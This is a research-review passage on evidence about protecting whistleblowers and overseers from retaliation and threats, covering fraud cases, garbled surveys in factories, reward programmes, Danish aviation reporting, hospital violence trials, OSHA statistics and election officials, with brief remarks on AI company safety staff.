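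### Employees who exposed corporate fraud

The best evidence from finance is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It excluded lawsuits that were dismissed or settled for small sums, so most of the allegations probably had some substance.

Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or employees revealed, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose job is to look for them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities changed significantly. Some said they had to move to another industry or another town. Dyck and colleagues found it surprising that any employees came forward.

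An employer can begin considering retaliation within days of a warning. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Two days after she met Lay, a lawyer at an outside firm advised Enron in writing on the risks of dismissing employees who report improper accounting, and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Watkins kept her job, but later testified that the chief financial officer had wanted her fired and had taken her computer. Enron went bankrupt that December, and in 2002 Congress made it illegal for public companies to punish employees for reporting fraud.

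### How common is retaliation?

These cases are good evidence of how retaliation works. At Millstone and, by the union's account, at Boeing, it came through routine decisions about appraisals and jobs. At Watts Bar, threats made in front of colleagues were enough to frighten people who had not reported anything. But the cases can't show how often employees suffer for raising concerns, because of how they came to attention.

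The 82% found by Dyck and colleagues is based on what employees alleged, so it does not measure the risk of being punished for reporting fraud. A participant in a 2001 NRC meeting said the agency substantiated only 5–10% of nuclear discrimination cases, according to a summary of the meeting. That figure does not measure an employee's risk either, because it counts only cases in which investigators could prove a motive. The participant argued that far more discrimination may go on than investigators can confirm.

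People who suffer retaliation are also more likely to become publicly known, because they sue or talk to reporters. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud and their employers retaliate against 200 of them. If 100 of those 200 go public, along with 22 of the other 800, then 100 of the 122 known cases (82%) will involve retaliation, although the true rate is 20%.

An employee who is intimidated into never reporting anything doesn't appear in any case file. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Its former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny, so any fraud they had committed was more likely to be discovered. The paper estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Employees may have reported some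 of the others without result.

Famous cases also tend to be failures. Investigators went to Millstone because it had more allegations than any other plant, and to Boeing because two aircraft had crashed. Plants where managers welcome bad news and fix the faults reported to them rarely attract an inquiry, so there is less evidence about what they do right. The interviews at Sequoyah are an exception.

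A better estimate would start with everyone who raised a concern, before anyone knew how they would fare. Millstone's concerns office opened about 14 cases a month in 1997. Researchers with access to records like these could follow each person's pay, ratings and employment for several years and compare them with those of colleagues who had similar earlier appraisals. This method would still miss anyone too frightened to contact the office.

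## Experiments and natural experiments on protecting people who report

Case histories seldom show whether a protection affected what employees did, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning who gets the protection. Where that is impossible, they look for a natural experiment, a change made for reasons other than research, such as a new law, and compare people it affected with people it did not. Most of these studies measure whether people speak up, and very few measure whether they stay in their jobs.

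### Garbled reporting in Bangladeshi clothing factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbled reporting at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that wanted to know how supervisors treated its workers. Interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone outside working hours, asking whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers analysed 2,143 of the surveys, after discarding those by an interviewer who had not followed the procedure and one from a worker under 18.

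A random draw decided whether each worker answered directly or through the garbled system, which recorded every yes as a yes but also turned 20% of the noes into yeses. Interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew that a recorded yes would not prove they had complained. This scheme keeps all genuine complaints, unlike the one in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, which can lose some.

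Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers answer yes. The system keeps those 100 yeses and changes 20% of the 900 noes to yes, which adds 180 and brings the recorded yeses to 280, or 28%. If r is the share who really said yes, the recorded share is r + 0.2 × (1 − r), or 0.2 + 0.8r. To find r, the researchers subtract 0.2 from the recorded share and divide by 0.8. Here (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.1, or 10%. A manager who got hold of the list would see 280 names, and only 36% of them would be people who had complained.

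If the system made a separate random draw for each no, the number of changed answers would vary by chance, and the estimate for 1,000 workers would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. That error is almost as large as the share of workers who reported sexual harassment when asked directly. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by fixing in advance which two of every ten answers the system would set to yes. In the example, this cuts the typical error to about 0.5 points.

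| Behaviour by the supervisor | Said yes to a direct question | Increase with garbling | Plausible range for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 1.5 to 7.4 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.8 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 2.5 to 7.0 points |

Garbling increased reports of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. These percentages are so large because very few workers reported either when asked directly. In percentage points, garbling had a similar effect on all three questions. The formula estimates only the share of workers who chose to say yes. Some harassed workers may have said no even with garbling, so the real rates could be higher.

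Interviewers also tried more familiar ways of winning trust. Some chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither clearly increased reporting by itself, although there are signs that they help when combined with garbling. Leaving identifying details off a form may reassure people less than employers expect.

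The main weakness is that the garbling itself may not explain the whole effect. The script that explained it also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance might have been enough for some of them. But when interviewers asked everyone directly, straight after the three questions, whether their supervisor had obstructed requests for leave, workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say yes. This counts against reassurance as the explanation, since they seem to have understood that the protection no longer applied. Confusion doesn't explain much of the effect either. About 9% of the garbled group got at least one comprehension question wrong, but the effects are still 3.6 to 3.8 points if all of those workers' answers are counted as no. Boudreau and colleagues suggest a cleaner test that uses the same script with a system that changes only one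 answer in 100.

The stakes were also low. Workers knew that senior managers would see only totals, and nobody investigated a supervisor because of an individual answer. By the study's estimates, only about 23% of the recorded complaints of physical harassment were genuine, so an employer acting on an individual record might be justified in sending the supervisor on a training course but not in dismissing him.

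About 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and only 8% of those teams had a second. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring two accusers would miss most cases. This is a practical objection to the two-accuser standard in Pei and Strulovici's model. But the victims may be less isolated than they appear, because the figures come from about seven workers per team and the teams averaged 53 people. At the estimated rate of 7.7%, a team of that size would have about four victims, most of whom this part of the survey would not have reached.

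A safety team at an AI company may be too small for garbling. If ten people answer and the system sets exactly two answers to yes, a third recorded yes proves that somebody complained, and a vindictive manager could punish the whole team. A separate random draw for each answer would hide this, but the estimate would then be too noisy to use. Pooling answers from the whole company would protect people better but wouldn't show which team has the problem.

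### A cushion against dismissal

Garbling hides who complained, whereas unemployment benefits reduce the financial loss for someone whose employer finds out and fires them. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in these benefits to test whether they make American employees more willing to report hazards to the workplace safety regulator. They found that complaints about individual workplaces rose after the increases, as did the numbers of violations and penalties.

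The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. We would expect this pattern if fear had been keeping people quiet. It also helps with the study's main weakness, that governments don't raise benefits at random. A change in the local economy might lead to both higher benefits and more dangerous workplaces, but it wouldn't as easily explain why the effect appeared mainly in firms where employees had most to fear.

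The extra violations show that at least some of the new complaints were sound, but the new complaints may have been sound less often than the old ones. If 100 complaints used to uncover 50 violations and 120 now uncover 54, violations have risen even though only 4 of the 20 extra complaints uncovered one.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos measured reporting, but not whether the people who complained kept their jobs. The effect of benefits also depends on how large they are relative to what a person could lose. Suppose a factory worker thinks that reporting a hazard carries a 20% risk of dismissal, which would cost her $30,000. Her expected loss is $6,000, and an extra $5,000 in benefits if she were dismissed would reduce it to $5,000. For an AI researcher who faced the same risk and stood to lose $2 million in unvested equity, the same benefits would reduce the expected loss from $400,000 to $399,000.

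### Paying people who report fraud

The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The government can investigate and take over the case. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied what happened after appeals court decisions increased these rewards. People filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and took over a larger share. A larger share also ended in settlement.

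The rising shares are stronger evidence than a rise in the number of successful cases would be, because the share of cases that the government took over should have fallen if higher rewards had mainly attracted worthless claims. However, a settlement does not prove guilt, since a company may pay to end an expensive case.

Critics of rewards worry that employees will go straight to the government for the money, before their employer can fix the problem. In an earlier version of the research, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of the people who sued had first reported the problem internally, and that only 30% of cases ended in settlement. But people were less likely to report internally at poorly governed firms, which were also less likely to open an internal investigation and more likely to retaliate. Many of the employees who bypassed their managers may therefore have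 been right to distrust them.

The same researchers' 2019 paper, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, used court documents, a professional networking site and background checks to trace the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 whistleblowers after they sued under the act. It estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, or roughly 17 months of pay for someone earning $100,000. It concluded that the rewards seemed adequate and that the damage to careers was less severe than earlier research had found.

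These results are more hopeful than those from the corporate fraud cases, in which 82% of named employees alleged some form of retaliation. The samples differ because court records include people whose cases never became famous, though the records still leave out anyone who didn't sue because they expected to be ruined. People who leave a profession may also stop updating their online profiles, which would make the worst outcomes harder to find. A reward paid years later compensates someone for losing a job but doesn't help them keep it.

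Rewards may also deter fraud. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a researcher named Lee estimated that state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, for example from 10% to 9.3%. Lee found a similar effect for the programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission started in 2011, but that programme also improved protection from retaliation, so its effect can't be attributed to rewards alone.

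Rewards for reporting AI safety risks would be hard to fund. Under the False Claims Act, the reward comes out of the money the government recovers, but a report that a model is dangerous may prevent a disaster without recovering any money.

### Denmark's law on reporting mistakes

In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to release the contents of safety reports under the freedom of information law. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), the number of reports in 1998 was half the number in 1996. Air traffic controllers also feared punishment for their mistakes, and some did not report when aircraft came too close to each other. The chairman of their association described the problem on national television in 2000, and parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

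Danish law gives air traffic controllers, pilots and mechanics strong reasons to report incidents. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Investigators who reveal a reporter's identity without permission commit an offence, and so does anyone who fails to report. Employers can still retrain a controller or take him off duty if his skills have slipped, but not as a punishment.

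Reports to Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. Most of this 65-fold increase probably came from the new system also covering matters such as equipment faults and small departures from procedure. The fairest comparison is reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, which rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

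The increase for pilots was smaller. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records a rise of more than 75% in reports about flight operations. The increase also lasted, with the aviation authority receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaging about 3,700 a year by early 2007.

These before-and-after counts can't show which part of the law worked, because immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report began together in August 2001. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, let them report by computer, hired investigators and told people what their reports had led to. The fall after 1997 is some evidence that confidentiality matters by itself, because only confidentiality had been lost. But neither change has a comparison group, such as a neighbouring country's controllers over the same years.

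The Danish law protects people who admit their own mistakes, whereas George Galatis, at Millstone, accused his employer of breaking its licence. A similar rule would help an engineer who had accidentally left an AI agent connected to the internet, but it would do less for one whose manager had told her to leave the connection out of a safety report.

### Do more reports mean more safety?

An increase in reports is as ambiguous here as it was at Watts Bar, although GAIN Working Group E calls it a healthy sign. Suppose there were 60 close encounters between aircraft in the year before the Danish law and controllers reported 25% of them, or 15. A year later, they file 43 reports. Safety could have improved, with 90% of 48 encounters reported, or worsened, with 60% of 72 encounters reported.

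The best Danish evidence that reporting made flying safer concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The reports showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying and was confined to one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority began a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. According to Christensen, Danish private aircraft were involved in 23 incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

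The rise in 2003 may mean the campaign made pilots more aware of incursions and more willing to report them. The later fall is more encouraging, because there is no sign that people were reporting less in general. But the 83% fall from the 2003 peak exaggerates the improvement, since the fall from 2002 to 2006 was 61%. With only one airport involved, fewer training flights could also explain some of the fall.

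*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* also supports the link between reporting and safety. It found that workplaces became less safe when immigration enforcement deterred workers from complaining. Establishing the link more firmly would require an independent count of dangerous events, which radar recordings could provide for aircraft and automatic logs could provide for AI agents.

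### Violence prevention in hospitals

Preventing attacks is another way to protect people at work, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials in hospitals. Arnetz, Hamblin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Patient-to-Worker Violence in Hospitals*, studied 41 high-risk units at seven hospitals in the American Midwest. They randomly assigned 21 units to a prevention programme, while the other 20 carried on as usual. Researchers and hospital representatives met once, for up to 45 minutes, with the supervisor of each unit in the programme and showed them three years of records of violence against the unit's staff. The supervisor and staff then drew up their own plan to reduce it.

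Six months later, the rate of recorded violence was 52% lower in those units than in the others, after allowing for earlier differences. The plausible range was wide, from 20% to 71%. After two years, the rate of injuries from violence was 63% lower, with a range of 17% to 83%.

Recorded violence is an unreliable measure because staff had failed to report nearly nine in ten incidents before the trial. A drop in reporting from 11% to 5% of incidents in the units with the programme would alone account for the fall in recorded violence. The result for injuries is harder to attribute to a change in reporting, since an injury counted only if the employee filed a claim and went to the staff clinic.

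Prevention can also increase recorded violence, because it makes staff more aware of incidents. For this reason Andersen, Jaspers and colleagues (2024), in *A participatory and comprehensive intervention to improve violence prevention*, used staff ratings as their main outcome rather than violence. Staff rated how far their unit kept adjusting its prevention work in light of past incidents. The study recruited 16 psychiatric wards and prison units in Denmark, three of which dropped out, and started the programme in different units at randomly chosen times. The ratings improved significantly in the wards but not in the prisons, where some secondary measures improved.

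Training staff to handle aggression has weaker support. *Effectiveness of the interventions against workplace violence*, a 2022 review, cites an earlier review of nine trials that found the evidence on such training extremely uncertain. *Effects of Integrated Workplace Violence Management Intervention on Occupational Coping Self-Efficacy*, a Taiwanese trial with 75 emergency nurses, found that training made nurses more confident that they could deal with violence, though this does not necessarily mean that they are attacked less often or are more likely to stay.

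None of these trials had staff retention as a main outcome. Arnetz and colleagues had already linked the hospitals' violence records to personnel records to calculate hours worked, so counting departures might have taken little extra effort. Detecting a difference would have been harder. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in annual turnover from 20% to 18%, a trial needs about 6,000 people in each group, and more if it assigns whole units rather than individuals.

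Preventing violence may help to keep staff. *Workplace Violence Against Nurses and Its Association With Mental Health*, a survey of 116,345 nurses in China, found that 27% had experienced violence in the past year and that those nurses were more likely to intend to leave. But the nurses answered all the questions at one time, so the survey has the same weakness as the Canadian study of public health workers.

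Some studies of nurses have measured turnover, but mostly for programmes that address leadership, working hours or bullying between colleagues rather than violent patients. Corthésy-Blondin, Negrini and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Psychosocial Work Environment to Prevent Sickness Absence and Turnover*, found 14 articles that measured sickness absence, turnover or intention to quit. Turnover fell after some programmes to stop mistreatment by colleagues and after one leadership course. Where researchers tried a programme in several hospitals, turnover fell in some and rose or stayed the same in others. Most of the studies compared nurses before and after a programme, with no control group. The only randomised trial, of 44 nurses, measured intention to quit, which was lower after four weeks but back near its starting level after eight.

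### Which studies measured reporting and which measured departures

Only the nurse programmes in the table have results for staff turnover. Dey and colleagues also followed whistleblowers' careers, but did not test whether larger rewards kept people in their jobs.

| Protection | Study | What researchers measured | Effect | Departures measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled answers | Boudreau and colleagues | Reporting of harassment | Up by 4.4 to 4.8 percentage points | No |
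| Larger unemployment benefits | Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Reporting of safety hazards, violations, penalties | All increased | No |
| Larger rewards | Dey and colleagues | Reporting of fraud through lawsuits, share settled | Both increased | No |
| State reward laws | Chicago Booth | Probability of accounting fraud | Down by 7% | No |
| Compulsory, confidential reporting without punishment | GAIN Working Group E | Reporting of aircraft too close together | Up from 15 to 40–50 a year | No |
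| Violence records and action plans for hospital units | Arnetz and colleagues | Recorded violence, injuries | Violence 52% lower at six months, injuries 63% lower at two years | No |
| Joint violence prevention by staff and managers | Andersen and colleagues | Staff ratings of prevention work | Better in psychiatric wards, no clear change in prisons | No |
| Programmes on bullying, leadership and working hours for nurses | Corthésy-Blondin and colleagues | Sickness absence, turnover, intention to quit | Inconsistent | Yes, in some studies |

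## How anti-retaliation laws and security programmes have performed

Anti-retaliation laws and security programmes produce records such as upheld complaints, settlements and convictions. These show how often people used a protection and how their cases ended, but seldom whether the protection kept anyone in the job.

### What happens to a retaliation complaint

The largest set of records comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor. OSHA investigates retaliation under 25 federal laws, which cover workplace safety, nuclear power, aviation and fraud at public companies. Each law defines which reports an employer may not punish (protected disclosures) and sets its own deadline and standard of proof.

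Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, written for employers, describes how the US Department of Labor handles retaliation complaints. Investigators first check that a complaint meets the law's minimum requirements. If it does, they open a case, ask for the employer's account, let the employee answer it, interview witnesses and read documents. They may also try to mediate. If they find no reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, they dismiss the complaint. Under the workplace safety law, even if they find for the employee, the case only goes to the department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue.

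Between October 2017 and September 2023, OSHA recorded 19,003 outcomes and upheld 203 complaints.

| Subject of the law | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | 12,957 | 0.8% | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Nuclear power | 159 | 1.3% | 27% | 57% | 14% |
| Aviation | 484 | 2.7% | 17% | 68% | 12% |
| Fraud at public companies | 803 | 1.1% | 19% | 58% | 21% |
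| All laws | 19,003 | 1.1% | 24% | 57% | 18% |

In the last of those years, OSHA upheld 23 complaints and dismissed 2,154. Another 868 ended in settlements, and employees withdrew 562. OSHA recorded 744 more outcomes than the year before but upheld seven fewer complaints.

The table leaves out complaints that never became cases. In fiscal 2025 (the year to September 2025), OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. As of May 2026, OSHA had posted outcomes only through fiscal 2023. If the 2025 cases end in the same proportions as earlier ones, about 36 employees will win and 800 will settle, which is 6% of everyone who complained. OSHA didn't necessarily fail the other 94%, since many of them had gone to the wrong agency.

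OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, but its figures don't show how much employers paid or whether anyone got their job back. A deal like George Galatis's at Millstone, where he left with severance, would count as a success even though it adds to attrition.

### How long it takes

OSHA reports that the average open case was 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 187 a year earlier, after special teams worked through the oldest cases. These figures don't measure how long OSHA takes to reach a decision. For example, if every case took 300 days and new ones arrived steadily, the average open case would be 150 days old.

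The best national figure for completed investigations is about a decade old. According to the Washington Examiner's *Inspector general*, OSHA received 9,151 complaints between October 2012 and March 2014 and investigated 4,475 of them, or roughly 6,500 complaints and 3,200 investigations a year. Investigations took 238 days on average. Complaints have since more than doubled, but the number of investigations has hardly changed.

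Some of the laws, including the one on corporate fraud, let an employee take the case to federal court if OSHA misses a deadline. About 11% of cases under the corporate fraud law ended this way, which is another sign of delay. The workplace safety law does not give employees this option.

Waits like these would be a serious problem in AI, where developers release new models every few months. If a company dismissed a safety tester for objecting to a release, she would probably still be waiting for a ruling long after the public had begun using the model. She could win compensation, but the ruling would come too late to affect the release.

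### What auditors found

The Labor Department's inspector general has audited the programme repeatedly. In 2010, auditors found that about 80% of investigations under three of the laws lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to the inspector general's 2015 report, *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs*. OSHA had upheld 2% of the complaints in that audit, and 77% had ended in dismissal or withdrawal, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*, and those proportions have changed little since.

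The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) is a later audit of the region that includes California, where a former OSHA investigator had reported that the system was breaking down. It found no misconduct, but 96% of the sampled investigations were incomplete, and investigators had missed the legal deadline in 88% of cases, by an average of 634 days. This was partly because they had about twice the national average caseload, so the figures are probably worse than those for the country as a whole.

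By OSHA's figures, the programme has since shrunk from the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2026. The department has proposed cutting that to 76 and moving responsibility for the 24 laws that aren't about workplace safety, including those on nuclear power, aviation and corporate fraud, to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA argues that it could then handle safety cases faster. It also acknowledges that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards, because they would expect to wait too long for help.

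Federal employees mostly go through the Office of Special Counsel instead. Its *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) counts nearly 400 favourable outcomes in cases about prohibited personnel practices, a category that includes retaliation but is much wider. Nobody can calculate a success rate from that figure without knowing how many of the complaints alleged retaliation. Delay is also a concern here, and in September 2026 GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* recommended that the Department of Homeland Security resolve retaliation complaints on time.

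### Why so few complaints succeed

A success rate of 1% could mean that most complaints are weak. Filing is free, and someone fired for poor work may sincerely believe that a safety report was the real reason. Employers also have an incentive to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves OSHA to rule on the rest. But even excluding settlements, withdrawals and cases that went to court, OSHA upheld fewer than 2% of the complaints it decided.

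Enforcement may also be poor. The audits support this, since an investigator who never interviews a key witness is likely to miss some retaliation. But an incomplete file can still lead to the right decision, and the auditors' headline figures don't show how many dismissals were wrong. The department could find out by asking experienced investigators to reopen a random sample of dismissed cases. Reversing 2% of the dismissals would suggest that the claims were weak, while reversing 30% would suggest that enforcement was.

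The workplace safety law also places a heavier burden of proof on employees than the laws on nuclear power, aviation and corporate fraud do. Under that law, an employee has to show that the employer would not have punished her without the report. Under the other laws, she needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. The other laws also allow 90 or 180 days to file, compared with 30 under the workplace safety law.

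Employees win about twice as often under laws with an easier standard of proof, but that is still only 1.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% under the stricter laws. This suggests that lowering the burden of proof would not be enough to make most claims succeed, although the comparison is imperfect because an easier standard may attract weaker claims. Motive remains hard to prove under any standard, as the Millstone investigators found.

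A law that works well can still have a low success rate for complaints. If employers fear the law and rarely retaliate, most of the remaining complaints will be unfounded. Success rates therefore can't show whether a law protects people. A better measure would be how often people who raise concerns lose their jobs in places with and without the law, but OSHA's records cover only people who filed complaints.

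### Prosecuting threats against election officials

The Justice Department launched its Election Threats Task Force in June 2021 to investigate threats against people who run elections. Election workers had referred more than 2,000 threats to the FBI by 2024, according to Good Morning America. The department had opened 100 investigations, charged 20 people and won 15 convictions.

Prosecutors filed about one charge for every 100 reports, but this ratio understates what the task force achieved. According to an early Department of Justice briefing, in half of the investigations where agents identified the sender, that person had contacted the victim more than once, so one case could account for several reports. Many other messages were abusive but did not threaten unlawful violence, and the First Amendment protects much abusive speech. Prosecutors charged one offender in ten if 200 of the 2,000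 reports described crimes by different people, and one in fifty if 1,000 did.

Courts treated the cases that reached them as serious. The Department of Justice's *Election Threats* lists 20 cases as of October 2024, and leaves out a defendant whom a jury acquitted. By then, judges had sentenced 12 people. Ten went to prison, eight of them for 18 months or more. James Clark got three and a half years for a bomb threat against an official in the office of Arizona's secretary of state. In five of the 20 cases, the targets were candidates, party staff or a party office rather than people who run elections.

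Election officials complained that cases were few and slow. Katelyn Jones threatened a Michigan election official after the 2020 election, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced her to 30 days in prison. By then the country was preparing for the next presidential election. An official deciding in 2021 or 2022 whether to stay in the job would have seen very few convictions.

The task force no longer appears to be operating. Its web page is now in the Justice Department's archive. *The Justice Department Hasn't Taken Its Usual Steps* (Pagliery, 2026) reported that the department had fired most of the lawyers in the Public Integrity Section, which led the task force, and deleted a 281-page guide to prosecuting election crimes. *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the department had also restricted state officials' access to briefings on threats.

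Some election officials now see the federal government as a source of pressure. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes state officials who must choose between following federal directives they distrust and risking a criminal investigation. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a campaign group, reports in *DOJ, DHS Sued Over Baseless Threats to Prosecute Election Workers* (2026) that in October 2026 nonprofit voter groups and unions representing election workers were challenging what they call baseless threats to prosecute those workers. Any overseer who relies on one government department for protection runs the same risk, because new leaders can withdraw the protection or threaten the overseer.

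Nobody seems to have measured whether the prosecutions kept officials in their jobs. The task force began soon after the 2020 election and covered the whole country, so there is no comparison group of officials who were outside its reach. Turnover kept rising while the task force operated, but might have risen faster without it.

### Hiding addresses and raising penalties

States have passed their own laws to protect officials. California has long given victims of domestic violence a substitute mailing address to keep their real one out of public records. It opened the scheme to health officials in 2020 and later to election workers and other public employees who face threats because of their work. In 2021 Colorado made it a crime to post a public health worker's personal information online in a way that endangers the worker or their family, and it extended similar protection to election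 officials the next year. Oregon made harassing election workers a specific offence in 2022 and lets them keep their home addresses out of public records. Nevada made it a felony in 2023 to threaten or intimidate an election worker.

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, the best-known privacy law for public officials, in 2020 after an attack on a judge's family. That July, a lawyer who had once had a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge in the state, came to her home dressed as a delivery driver. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses, and lets them sue companies that refuse.

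Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022. It bars data brokers from selling the personal information of federal judges and their close relatives. Other businesses and websites generally have 72 hours to take such information down after a written request. News reporting is exempt. The act does not cover health officials, election officials or people who test AI.

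These laws deal with only part of the problem. Health departments reported far more abuse on social media than demonstrations at homes, and election officials who received threats in person usually received them at the office, whose address is public. Hiding a home address may still matter a great deal to the few people who would otherwise be followed home, and those are the most dangerous cases.

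Tougher penalties do little to deter people who expect never to face charges. Threatening to kill someone was already a crime everywhere, and criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Such laws might help more by giving local police and prosecutors a clear offence to use, so that they stop treating threats against officials as someone else's responsibility.

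No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws helped keep officials in their jobs. Judges would be a poor group to study, since federal judges serve for life and few resign. Election officials are more promising, because states passed their laws in different years and good turnover records go back to 2000.

But any effect on turnover may be too small to detect. Turnover among chief election officials was 41% in 2020–2024, about 5 percentage points above the earlier trend. If a law prevented a fifth of those extra departures, turnover would fall to 40%. A simple comparison would need about 38,000 offices with the law and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting that drop, but the national records cover only 6,290. If half of those offices were in states with such a law, researchers could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.5 points or more, so the law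 would have to prevent most of the extra departures. The states that pass these laws may also be the ones with the worst threats, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. A study that finds no effect on turnover would therefore be weak evidence that the laws don't work.

### Guards, glass and lawyers

Employers and local governments have also paid for physical protection. Some election offices now have bulletproof glass and panic buttons, according to KLCC's *Bulletproof glass and panic buttons* (2026). Lopez reports that police have taken on a growing role in securing elections since 2020 (*As American elections become more tense, officials are turning to local police*, 2026).

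Local protection is partly making up for lost federal help. According to ProPublica, the federal cybersecurity agency used to assess election offices for physical and digital weaknesses, but the Trump administration froze that work and eventually fired or transferred all of the agency's election specialists. A Homeland Security spokesperson said the agency had departed from its legal mission. In April 2026 testimony, the Brennan Center (2026) argued that threats to elections rarely affect only one county or state. A sheriff guarding one election office is badly placed to notice that the same person has threatened officials in other states.

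Nobody seems to have compared turnover in offices with and without these measures, and a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose 25% of officials in heavily threatened offices would leave without new security and 20% leave with it, while 12% leave in quiet offices that never needed any. Comparing the 20% with the 12% would suggest that security drives people away, even though it prevented a fifth of the departures from the threatened offices.

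Legal help deals with lawsuits and investigations, which guards can't stop. The Election Official Legal Defense Network, which a nonpartisan group set up in 2021, matches election officials with volunteer lawyers. By the logic of the *Plata o Plomo?* model, free lawyers reduce the harm a hostile group can do with a lawsuit, so able people should be more willing to take the job and stay in it. This is plausible, especially for officials who couldn't afford a lawyer, but no study seems to have tested whether officials with access to the network stay longer.

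The same is true of peer support, such as putting a threatened official in touch with others who have been threatened. It is cheap and probably does little harm. The closest evidence comes from the nursing programmes, which had mixed results.

### Which measures have reduced attrition?

No study has yet shown that a measure against threats or retaliation reduces attrition among overseers. Higher pay is the closest to a proven way of keeping public employees, and the evidence for it comes from schools. In the early 2000s, North Carolina paid an annual bonus of $1,800 to certain maths, science and special education teachers in poor or failing schools. Charles Clotfelter and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the bonus cut turnover among those teachers by about 17%, equivalent to a fall from 30% to 25%.

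Those teachers were leaving hard jobs rather than fleeing death threats, so the result may not apply to intimidated officials. It does suggest that a modest raise would keep some low-paid election officials in their jobs. For safety staff at AI companies, a bonus of that size would be trivial, and a large one from their employer could make them more afraid to speak up.

Better staffing should help in principle, since an official with a deputy can take time off after a threat and have someone else answer the phone. The evidence is indirect and mixed. Scarce resources are linked to plans to leave, but workload is not clearly linked to actual turnover.

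There is good evidence that three other measures led more people to report problems: garbling answers (randomly changing some so that no one can be sure who reported a problem), higher unemployment benefits and larger rewards. There is also good evidence that action plans for hospital units reduced recorded violence and injuries. The reporting studies are directly relevant if the aim is to stop overseers from keeping quiet. But someone who feels able to report a problem may then face retaliation and leave, so a measure that gets more people to report could also cause more overseers to leave.

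Address confidentiality, tougher penalties, federal prosecutions, office security, legal defence and peer support remain untested as ways of keeping people in their jobs. So do anti-retaliation laws, despite decades of complaints filed under them, because OSHA's figures don't cover what happens to employees after their cases close. These measures may still work, and people who face credible threats need protection whether or not it affects turnover.

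Security funding would be the easiest to test. A state with too little money to equip every office that applied could choose among the applicants by lottery, as Brazil did with its audits, and count departures over the next four years. If new security cut turnover from 25% to 20%, the state would need about 1,100 funded offices and 1,100 unfunded ones to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Few states have that many offices, so several would have to run the lottery together.

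## Threats and retaliation against AI company employees

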